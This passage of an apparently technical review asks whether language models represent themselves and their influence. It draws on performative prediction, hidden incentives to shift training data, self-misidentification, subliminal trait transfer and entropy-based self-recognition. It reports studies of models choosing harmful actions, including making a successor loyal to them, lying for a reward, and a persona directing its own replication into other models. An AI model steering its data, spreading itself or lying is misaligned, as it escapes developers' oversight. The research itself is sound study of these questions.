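A model's earlier mistakes can also make its later answers less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assigned a number to each word in a list and had models keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth word. Even models with more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect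 after an error-free record, got worse after a faulty one. The effect may depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models stay accurate when they only add one to a written counter each turn, even where they fail to keep the running total.

Sinha and colleagues think the models are just producing a likely continuation. In human writing, a string of errors suggests a careless author, who will probably make more. In the prize game's terms, the hidden fact is now the kind of author who is writing, and the model treats the answers under its own name as evidence about that author.

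In one model family, the versions trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This fits the claim by Douglas and colleagues that training a model on its own outputs makes it less deluded. But Sinha and colleagues offer another explanation. The thinking models worked out each new step without referring to their previous answers, and deleting the record helped ordinary models too. A model that doesn't consult its record can't be misled by it, so the result doesn't show whether the thinking models represent the record as their own.

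Ownership may also matter less when the facts are easy to check. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models accepted corrections to their own drafts less readily than a model that had not written the draft. A program had verified that each correction was right, and the models showed little or no such tendency. Kumaran and colleagues found their large effect on questions whose answers the model could not look up, and the formal argument also implies that the risk of self-delusion is greatest there.

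## Predictions that change what they predict

The intervention rule concerns what a predictor should infer from its own outputs. How training scores those outputs determines whether the predictor also gains by representing their effects. A performative prediction affects the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because drivers heard it would be the fastest. Other performative predictions cause the outcome they describe. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to collapse, customers may withdraw their money until it does.

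A predictor that represented its own influence could use that representation in two ways. It could account for the drivers' reaction and forecast the traffic accurately, or it could steer the traffic by issuing whatever forecast made the traffic easiest to predict.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probabilities they reported and on what then happened. The rule is proper if, when the true probabilities are q, no report p has a higher expected score than q itself:

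S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. A rule that scored forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual weather would be improper, because reporting 70 per cent would average 0.58 and reporting 100 per cent would average 0.70. The log score uses the logarithm of that probability instead, so reporting 70 per cent averages −0.61, compared with −0.69 for 50 per cent and −0.76 for 90 per cent. The log score is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so language models train on a strictly proper scoring rule.

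This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the weather. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. They were interested in proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would make forecasts but not pursue goals of their own.

Let f(p) be the true probability of the outcome after the forecaster reports p. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is accurate once its own effect is counted. Under a strictly proper rule, fixed points are the same as performatively stable reports, which no other report could beat on the outcomes that actually followed. A performatively optimal report is the one with the highest score when each possible report faces the outcomes that it would itself have produced:

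stable: p has the highest S(p′, f(p)) of all reports p′

optimal: p has the highest S(p, f(p)).

### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster reports the probability that a concert will sell out, and a confident forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets. Let

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6),

so that raising the report by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two and a half. The forecaster gets the quadratic score, another strictly proper rule, which is twice the probability given to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

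The only fixed point is 0.6, which has an expected score of 0.52. But when the forecaster's influence is included, the expected score is 0.1 + 1.3p − p², which reaches its maximum of 0.5225 at p = 0.65. The true probability is then 0.6125, so the best-scoring report overstates it by almost four percentage points.

To see why overstating pays, write q for the true probability and split the expected score into two parts:

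S(p, q) = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)².

The bracket measures how predictable the outcome is, and the last term is the penalty for inaccuracy. Moving the report from 0.6 to 0.65 raises the bracket by 0.0053 and the penalty by 0.0028, so the forecaster scores better by giving up a little accuracy for a more certain outcome. The same happens with cross-entropy, where the best report is about 0.646.

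If the fixed point were 0.5, a small push in either direction would not make the outcome easier to predict, and the best report would be accurate. If the fixed point were 0.9 and the influence were the same, the best report would be complete certainty that the concert will sell out, even though 7.5 per cent of concerts would still have seats left.

Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes that followed its last reports. If the first model reports 0.2, half the concerts sell out, so the second model reports 0.5. Then 57.5 per cent sell out, and after another round of retraining, 59.4 per cent do. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 0.6. A model that started at the best-scoring report of 0.65 would move away from it, to 0.6125 and then 0.603.

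### How far the best report strays

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this one, even when there is only one fixed point. For f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

They also measured the error in simulations with the quadratic score. With two outcomes, the largest errors matched their theoretical limit when the influence was weak or moderate, up to a slope of 0.5. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear relationships between reports and outcomes and solved 948 of them. The best report's straight-line distance averaged 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. In the concert example these distances are 0.053 and 0.071, so the example is fairly mild. The simulated relationships were invented, so they don't show how strongly real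 forecasts influence events.

Changing the scoring rule helps only when there are two possible outcomes. Some rules then make the best report arbitrarily accurate, but they must penalize the same error exponentially more near some probabilities than near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a better loss function wouldn't solve the problem if training did reward influence.

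### What ordinary training leaves out

When a corpus is fixed, the part of the gradient that comes from the model's influence on its data is zero. Ticket sales do respond to the forecast, so here that part isn't zero, but ordinary gradient descent still leaves it out. In the concert example, the full slope of the expected score is

4(f(p) − p) + 0.25(4p − 2).

The first term is the gain from a more accurate report, with the outcome held fixed. The second is the gain from the report's effect on the outcome. At 0.65 they are −0.15 and +0.15, which cancel, so 0.65 has the best score. At 0.6 they are 0 and +0.1.

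Gradient descent takes an outcome that has already happened and calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on it. On average this gives only the first term, so training settles at 0.6. Programmers use the term "stop-gradient" for treating something as constant in a calculation even though it depends on the weights. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, used this idea to identify training methods that would make an oracle accurate without rewarding it for steering. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, points out that updating a model's weights doesn't shift the data until the new model is deployed. A developer can therefore make thousands of updates between two deployments, and none of those updates is rewarded for the effects of the next deployment.

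Other methods do include the second term. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several, and the difference lies in what each method compares.

| Training procedure | Rewards influence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a fixed corpus | No | Predictions have no effect on the data |
| Repeated retraining on new data | No | Each round takes the data as given |
| Gradient descent on each outcome as it occurs | No | The calculation holds the outcome fixed |
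| Policy gradient, with the score as the reward | Yes | It makes reports more likely if high scores followed them |
| Q-learning on randomly chosen reports | Yes | It estimates the average score that follows each report |
| Search over training settings, using the total score over time | Yes | Earlier predictions affect later scores |

An influence model can still be useful under ordinary training because it can make forecasts more accurate. If the concert forecaster covers only one venue, it can learn 0.6 as a plain frequency, without modeling how its own reports contributed to that number. But to be right the first time about a new venue whose customers respond more strongly to forecasts, it has to work out how they will react to its own report. Training would reward that whenever such cases were common and no simpler clue, such as the venue's size, gave the same answer.

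Language models' influence on pretraining data comes from earlier models. A network might predict recent web pages better if it represented how chatbots have changed people's writing, but this would be knowledge about other systems.

### Strong influence and several fixed points

Retraining does not always converge as it does in the concert example. If raising the reported probability by ten points raised the true probability by twelve, each round of retraining would move the report further from the fixed point.

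There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecasts affect whether a bank suffers a run, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under their formula, retraining from a first forecast of 50 per cent leads to 10 per cent, and retraining from 70 per cent leads to 90 per cent. The first forecast therefore determines whether a run ends up unlikely or probable, and the score has no effect on this. To get the highest possible quadratic score, a forecaster would predict a run with certainty, and a run would then happen about 95 per cent of the time.

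A forecast of 90 per cent would be accurate in this example, but nobody would want it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data. It also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to strong influence. It proves that learning methods with low regret lead to stability without any special condition on the influence, if a mixture of models counts as a solution. A method has low regret if it does almost as well on the data it received as the best single model would have done in hindsight.

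In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model's predictions and partly on a stable signal that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video. In the basic version, the average outcome is αf* + βh, where f* is the stable signal, h is the model's prediction, and α and β are their strengths. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the prediction and the fixed point by β, so the predictions converge if β is between −1 and 1. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 per cent on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, and repeated retraining eventually settles on quality.

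When β is larger than 1, retraining can still converge if the training procedure penalises large predictions strongly enough. The final predictions then rank items in the same order as the stable signal, though their size may be wrong. So the predictions' influence over the data can be far stronger than the signal without retraining turning that influence into a goal.

### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a small change in the training procedure can start to reward a system for influencing its own inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender trained to predict clicks could become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

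They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. They built two very simple tests in which an incentive to shift the data is always present, to find out which algorithms reveal it.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number on the next step. The learner can accept a larger error now to make later predictions easier.

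The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point in the current round and adds one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages zero per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set up the training to count only the current round's reward, so a learner passes if it defects.

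Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly adjusts the learning algorithm's settings. With large populations and frequent replacements, learners often failed, even though the goal and each learner's own algorithm had not changed.

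One cause was that the replacement step scored learners after their earlier outputs had changed their situation. Krueger and colleagues also found a subtler cause. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperation correlates with high rewards even within a single round. Q-learning can pick up this correlation without a population of learners. It failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers gave it a particular starting history.

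The paper proposes a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner makes its environment easier, another gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation remained as high as 20 per cent with small populations and very short intervals.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected how often that type of user came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping failed because the copies of the service had become too different from one another for a strategy that worked in one to work in another. They built the changes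 in users into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase those changes.

These failures don't require a self-model. The learner in the first test consists of two adjustable numbers, and it fails if one of them is above 0.5. Selection copied that number because good scores followed, but the learner didn't represent why. A fixed habit like this is enough when the same output always helps. An influence model would become useful if the helpful output varied between situations, because the learner would then have to work out which output would have the right effect in each one.

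### Whether retraining pulls the world towards a model

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that tighter feedback could give language models a drive to modify the world, "driven purely by the prediction error minimization objective". In their example, a model's explanation of a formula spreads to human writers and then into the next model.

Suppose that 10 per cent of texts about the formula use this explanation before any model does, and that the share becomes 0.1 + 0.75p once a model uses it with probability p. The first model learns to use the explanation 10 per cent of the time. Writers then use it in 17.5 per cent of texts, the next model learns that rate, and the writers' share rises to 23.1 per cent. With further retraining, the share approaches a fixed point of 40 per cent.

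The feedback has spread the explanation, as Kulveit and Hadshar expected, but it has not reduced prediction error. Writers' choices are now more evenly divided, which makes them harder to predict and raises the lowest possible loss on each choice from 0.33 to 0.67 nats. A model that minimised its loss while accounting for its own influence would use the explanation only about 4 per cent of the time, keeping the writers' share to 13 per cent and its own loss to about 0.45. With other numbers, this minimisation and the feedback could push in the same direction, as they do when a concert forecast starts below 0.6. They are still separate processes, and ordinary retraining carries out only the feedback.

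Training strengthens a computation because it predicts the text, whether or not the computation helped cause that text. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to make the world more predictable may be present in the loop but hidden from gradient descent. The active-inference argument is right that models and human writing can become more alike, but this convergence is not a drive to reduce error by acting, and it does not push a network to represent its own influence.

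Hardt also applies his analysis to language models. Suppose that 90 per cent of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. With unlimited data and exact training, the gap between the model and the source shrinks by a tenth each round, so about a third of it remains after ten rounds. If all the data comes from the previous model, the model doesn't change. The gap doesn't grow in either case. The assumption that the model doesn't affect the source matters, though, because people who learned an explanation from a chatbot will also use it in text they write themselves.

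### Developers also choose among models

Developers train several candidate models, release the one they prefer and base later work on it, so they might select for influence even if gradient descent doesn't. Krueger and colleagues count methods for selecting models as a form of meta-learning, the family of procedures that revealed the incentive in their tests. The reply is therefore serious, but its strength depends on what developers compare when they choose a model.

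If developers test every candidate model on the same held-out text, no candidate has influenced that text, so none benefits from influence. If they instead release two candidates to separate groups of users and keep the more successful one, each candidate's effects on its own users can help determine which one they keep. Such a trial would normally measure something like satisfaction or continued use. It could reward a model for changing what users want, which is a real concern, but not for making the world easier to predict.

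Training on public text also weakens selection for models that make text more predictable, much as context swapping does. If one company's model made the web more predictable, competitors that trained on the same web would benefit equally, so that model would gain no advantage. With private conversation logs, one company's models can keep the benefit.

Selection among a few candidates also provides little information. In the concert example, the best-scoring report gains only 0.0025 per concert over the accurate one, and chance affects individual scores far more. Each forecaster would need about 20,000 concerts before the expected advantage matched the typical random difference between their averages. Population-based training overcame such noise by using many learners and replacing them often, and it copied the winners' weights. Developers who train a new network from scratch pass on only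 their choices of design and data, but those who keep updating and testing the same network also pass on whatever habits its weights contain.

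## Training on text that the model or its predecessors wrote

Pretraining gives a network no reward for influencing its corpus, but the corpus may already contain text by earlier models, or by an earlier version of the same network. Recognising such text might help the network predict it, even though the network can no longer change it. How much it helps depends on where the text came from. In the table below, synthetic data means text that a model generates for use in training.

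| Training text | Sign that the learner wrote it | Gain from detecting the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that include earlier models' output and discussion of those models | At most a name or a familiar style, among text by many other models | Better predictions of those pages |
| Synthetic data from another model | None; the style and any "I" belong to the other model | Little, if one model wrote all of it |
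| The model's own samples | A close match with its own probabilities | None, unless the data also includes other text |

### What it is worth to recognise the writer

Suppose people choose the word "crucial" 20 per cent of the time at a certain point in a sentence, and an older chatbot chooses it 80 per cent of the time. If half the corpus comes from each, a network that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 50 per cent, with an average loss of 0.69 nats. A network that can tell them apart can reduce this to 0.50 nats. Training therefore rewards detecting the chatbot's style, but the gain is the same whether the network represents the chatbot as its own predecessor or as an unrelated model.

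Identifying an older chatbot as its predecessor would help a new network predict the chatbot's text only if the network could use its own tendencies to predict the chatbot's. The usual order of training makes this difficult, because the network starts to resemble the chatbot during post-training, after it has finished learning from the web pages the chatbot wrote.

A model's own samples are a special case. If a model trains with cross-entropy on samples that nobody has selected or scored, the average change to its weights is proportional to

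E_{x∼p_θ}[∇ log p_θ(x)] = Σₓ ∇p_θ(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so training a model on its own samples doesn't, on average, push the weights in any direction, including towards a self-model. The samples teach the model something only if they come with outside information, such as a reward or the label "failure" on the padlock games that reduced self-delusion.

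Model-written text may also differ little from human text. A perfect predictor of human text would generate text indistinguishable from it. An imperfect predictor's samples can be detected because their average surprisal matches the entropy it predicted, which is usually not true of other text.

Although the average push is zero, any finite set of samples moves the weights at random. A phrase that occurs once in a thousand texts has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of a thousand, and a model that trains only on that sample may never produce it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the models lose rare content first and eventually degrade badly. They called this model collapse. In later experiments, keeping the original human data alongside the generated text prevented it. Collapse can happen without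 the model representing itself or where its training text came from.

### Models that give another model's name

Many models sometimes claim to be a different company's model. *Who do LLMs self identify as* tested 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60 per cent gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than one per cent of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Several Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly always named Claude when they gave a wrong name.

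Models make more errors about their identity when the questions are indirect. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid questions about identity in stories, pictures and hypothetical situations. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. It was 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 11 per cent for its successor, K2.6.

One possible cause is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Moonshot and two other companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. But a model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence of copying. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27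 models misidentified themselves, but their outputs differed too much from those of other models to suggest copying.

In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong showed that a student model can learn a teacher model's name from text that never mentions it. Zhong had several models answer 1,000 everyday questions, removed every item that named a model or a company, and used the remaining answers for fine-tuning. After training on answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the base model OLMo-3-32B identified itself as Claude 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent after training on answers written by people.

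Zhong attributes the effect to pretraining, where the student had already learned which style goes with which name. OLMo-3's pretraining corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Base models with more recent training data showed larger effects, and students usually named older, better-known versions of the teacher. When another model rewrote Claude's answers in the style of a caveman, the effect nearly disappeared in two of three students. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

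Style in the ordinary sense may not be the whole explanation. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* repeated the experiment with teachers that imitated one another, so that Gemini, for example, answered in the manner of Claude. The students' writing moved towards the imitated model's, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They still claimed to be the model that wrote the answers 17.7 points more often than after training on human-written answers, so the answers apparently kept some trace of their real writer.

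These students use information about who wrote their training text, but it leads them to misidentify themselves. They continue in Claude's style and give the name that usually goes with it, whereas a model that tracked sources would treat Claude's answers as Claude's rather than its own.

The new identity can also be shallow. Zhong fine-tuned a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, until it claimed to be Claude 40 per cent of the time. The model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, while Claude called the island's status contested.

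*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested the Chinese model GLM 5.2 by telling it that it was Claude. The rate at which it lied for a reward fell from more than 60 per cent of trials to 22 per cent, but giving it other assistant identities, including its own name, reduced lying about as much. It also exaggerated Claude's manner, using the phrase "I appreciate" in 61 per cent of its responses, compared with 1 per cent of the real Claude's, which suggests that GLM had learned a stereotype of Claude. Kimi K3, the other main model in the study, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 trials on July 17, 2026 and in none three days later, probably because Moonshot had changed how it ran the model.

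*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models given a false identity tended to favour that identity.

### Text about AI systems

Web pages also describe how AI systems behave, and these descriptions can affect a model's behaviour as well as the name it gives itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on corpora that differed mainly in what they said about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios, such as one in which it could make its successor loyal to it. The last column of the table below covers scenarios unrelated to any of the added documents.

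| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, main scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first and last models still differed after identical post-training, at 34 and 9 per cent when also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. But the model trained with added text about bad AI made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so models don't simply come to behave like the AI they read about. The scenarios were short, two-option questions, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

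*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that builds on the simulator view. The characters a base model can simulate include AI systems from fiction and earlier chatbots, and post-training selects and refines one character as the assistant. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

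The model learned more than a name, because stated facts about a character changed its behavior. But in both experiments, a prompt specified which character the model was. Pretraining rewarded learning how such characters behave, without rewarding the further step of working out that one of the descriptions applied to the network itself.

### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

A teacher model's output can affect a student model trained on it, even when the output seems to have no relevant content. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model told to love a particular animal, such as the cat, can pass on that preference through strings of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, a filter removes everything except numbers and separators, and the student trains on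 what is left. The student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain why. A simple version goes as follows. Let both start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's preference come from a small change Δ_T. Near θ₀, a small change Δ alters the network's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

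Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This guarantee requires both networks to start from the same weights, because otherwise a given weight could have a different function in each.

Later experiments make it less likely that only a network with the same starting weights can pick up the preference from the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small base models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design. Much of the effect could depend simply on how often each number appeared. In one model family, artificial lists that reproduced only these frequencies kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect.

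Similarity between teacher and student still made a large difference. Among students in the same family that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, Tang and colleagues found that the target animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same base model, and by 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and data order. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few per cent. Shared starting weights may not be the decisive similarity, because in a second family Tang and colleagues found slightly more transfer between models that shared only a corpus than between models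 that shared only starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) connects this to the training loss. Shifting a model's internal activity in the direction that represents a trait reduced its loss most reliably on text generated by the same model. Training can therefore reward a student for acquiring the teacher's trait, which helps it predict the numbers. Training does not have to reward recognising the teacher, since the student in the calculation above moves towards the teacher without representing who produced the outputs.

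Nief and colleagues provide further evidence against recognition. They fine-tuned a Qwen student with the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before a conversation) "You are Qwen". In testing, the student named wolves up to 50 per cent of the time with that prompt and about 13 per cent without it. When they used "You are ChatGPT" in both fine-tuning and testing, the figure reached 98 per cent. The name seems to have cued the new behaviour, and a false name worked better than the true one. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set, but Tang and colleagues did find it under those conditions.

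A student that trains only on its own text can also acquire another model's traits if that model scores the text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote every continuation, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. The students acquired the teacher's preference, and those that shared a base model with their teacher did not consistently acquire it more strongly.

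### Whether a series of models can be one self

Some proponents of active inference treat a whole series of models as a single agent. An individual model keeps no memory of the conversations it has after training, but the web records what it wrote and what people said about it. A later model can learn this history, identify with it, and form expectations about the future of the series. If it then writes text that helps fulfil those expectations, the next model will learn from that text too.

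The results of Tice and colleagues support one link in this chain by showing that what a corpus says about AI systems can change how the next model behaves. But their added documents described AI systems in general, and the experiment did not depend on whether a model descended from the systems in its training text.

One objection is that a learned name or style is only self-description. If models tracked their descent, they should at least name the right ancestor, but training on 1,000 answers was enough to make OLMo-3 claim to be ChatGPT or Claude, though it is unrelated to both.

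A fact that a model learns about itself from text can still be part of its self-model, since people also learn their names and family histories from others. It counts only if the model uses it in the way the opening section's definition of a self-model requires.

To track sources, a model would have to treat its predecessors' text differently from other text. This could keep it from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three web pages make the same claim, and each would raise the odds that it is true by a factor of 4 if they were independent. Starting from even odds, the claim would be 98 per cent likely. But if the model's predecessor wrote two of the pages with only the third as its source, the three pages provide no more evidence than one, and the claim is 80 per cent likely. A model that ignored this would treat its predecessor's repetition as confirmation, much as a self-deluded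 model does with its own guesses. However, the correction depends on identifying that a chatbot copied the claim, and would be the same if the chatbot were a competitor's. Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward the correction either, because a model lowers its loss by predicting what pages say, whether or not it is true.

Knowing about an earlier assistant could help a new one forecast its own behaviour, especially early in post-training, but the forecast would often be wrong where developers had changed something. For example, Kimi K2.5's record of false identity claims would have been a poor guide to K2.6.

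An influence model would require an earlier model to choose its outputs for their effect on a later one. *Persona self replication experiment* comes closest to showing this. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to play an "awakened" character taken from online communities, and gave it fine-tuning tools and Claude as a helper. The fine-tuned model directed training that reproduced the character in an unmodified GPT-4o and then in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company. The original character had difficulty telling the copy from itself.

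The experiment suggests that a character can continue in a network with entirely different weights. However, the researchers supplied the tools and the task, and a good imitation might pass the same comparison.

Habits and hidden traits pass more easily between versions fine-tuned from the same weights than between networks trained from scratch, so the case for calling the fine-tuned versions one self is stronger. But shared traits don't prove it, because children also inherit their parents' mannerisms and are still separate people.

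## What fine-tuning changes: models that recognise their own text

Training a model on its own samples does not change it on average unless something outside the model selects or scores the samples. Reinforcement learning supplies a score, which lets the consequences of a model's outputs shape its weights. Base models seem to lack self-recognition, but models fine-tuned only to imitate other writers can show it, so it does not require this kind of feedback.

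### Learning from scored samples

Let D be a collection of prompts x with reference responses y* for supervised fine-tuning, and let r(x, y) be the reward that the model's own response y earns in reinforcement learning. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a response. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, set the two gradients side by side. On average, the weights move in these directions:

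supervised fine-tuning: E_{(x,y*)∼D}[∇ log π_θ(y* | x)]

reinforcement learning: E_{x∼D, y∼π_θ}[r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

Here ∇ log π_θ is the direction that makes a response more likely. The supervised rule is the negative of the cross-entropy gradient, and the reinforcement rule is the policy gradient.

Differentiating the average reward, Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y), gives the policy gradient in one step, because the weights affect only the probabilities in this sum and ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇ log π_θ. The policy gradient consists entirely of the extra term that vanishes in pretraining, where the corpus is fixed, with the reward in place of the loss.

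Suppose only the reference response earns a reward, and the model currently gives it a probability of 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning raises the response's score in proportion to 0.8, the distance from 0.2 to 1. The policy gradient raises it in proportion to 0.16 on average, because the model writes that response only a fifth of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to write something it would never have tried, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does.

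The two methods differ in who wrote the text and whether its results determined how much the model learned from it, not in the loss function. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful outputs is equivalent, up to a positive factor, to the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The retraining on won games that taught a model to start with a diamond was an example of such fine-tuning.

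Developers often sample several responses to one prompt and compare them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, gives the weight of each response as its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

Reinforcement learning can reward a token for its effect on the model's own later tokens. Suppose a model works through half of its problems before answering and answers the rest at once. It is right 90 per cent of the time when it works through the problem and 50 per cent when it doesn't, so its average reward is 0.7. Relative to that average, working scores +0.2 and answering at once scores −0.2, so training makes working more likely. Supervised fine-tuning would only have taught the model how often its demonstrators worked, even if it made much worse use of the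 working than they did. The reward depends on the model's own competence, but a model could get it through a fixed habit of working, without representing that competence.

### More certain on their own text

G. and Lindsey looked for self-recognition in the entropy of models' predictions. They reasoned that a model might benefit from committing more firmly to what comes next when it is producing a text than when it is only reading one. They describe this as a shift from simulation to "enaction", in which a model treats a character's words as its own actions.

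The main model they tested was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Its median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of 0.02 nats is close to certainty. A model has about that much when it gives one token a probability of 99.7 per cent and a single alternative the rest. But the replies differed from the web pages in subject and style as well as authorship, and only the replies had chat markers around them.

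To separate these factors, G. and Lindsey had Llama and four models from other developers answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. Llama then read all the answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and as plain text without chat markers. It was most certain on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. When G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's answers, each model was most certain on its own. If Llama's answers had simply been easier to predict, all five would have been most certain on Llama's.

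The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same answers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the post-trained version had written them. The Olmo 3 models provide a better test because G. and Lindsey had each version read text it had generated itself. The base version still showed essentially no gap.

The effect grows with model size. Among models with about 2 billion weights, entropy on a model's own text was no lower than on other models' text, and sometimes slightly higher. Among models with around 70 billion weights, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text. The exact figures are less certain than the trend because each of the four size classes contained only two or three models.

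G. and Lindsey also tested whether the effect belongs to the assistant character or to the network that plays it. They had all five models play the same character, a pirate in one run and a scientist in another, and each model was still most certain on its own text. They then had Llama write as each of eight characters and read each text as each of the eight. Entropy was lower when the reader and writer were the same character, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern.

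They conclude that two things lower entropy: how likely a text is under the model and how much the model has trained on text of that kind. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports the role of familiarity. It found that entropy falls faster during reinforcement learning on prompts from the same field as the training data than on other prompts. A model could therefore be more certain on its own text because that text is of a kind on which training has made it confident.

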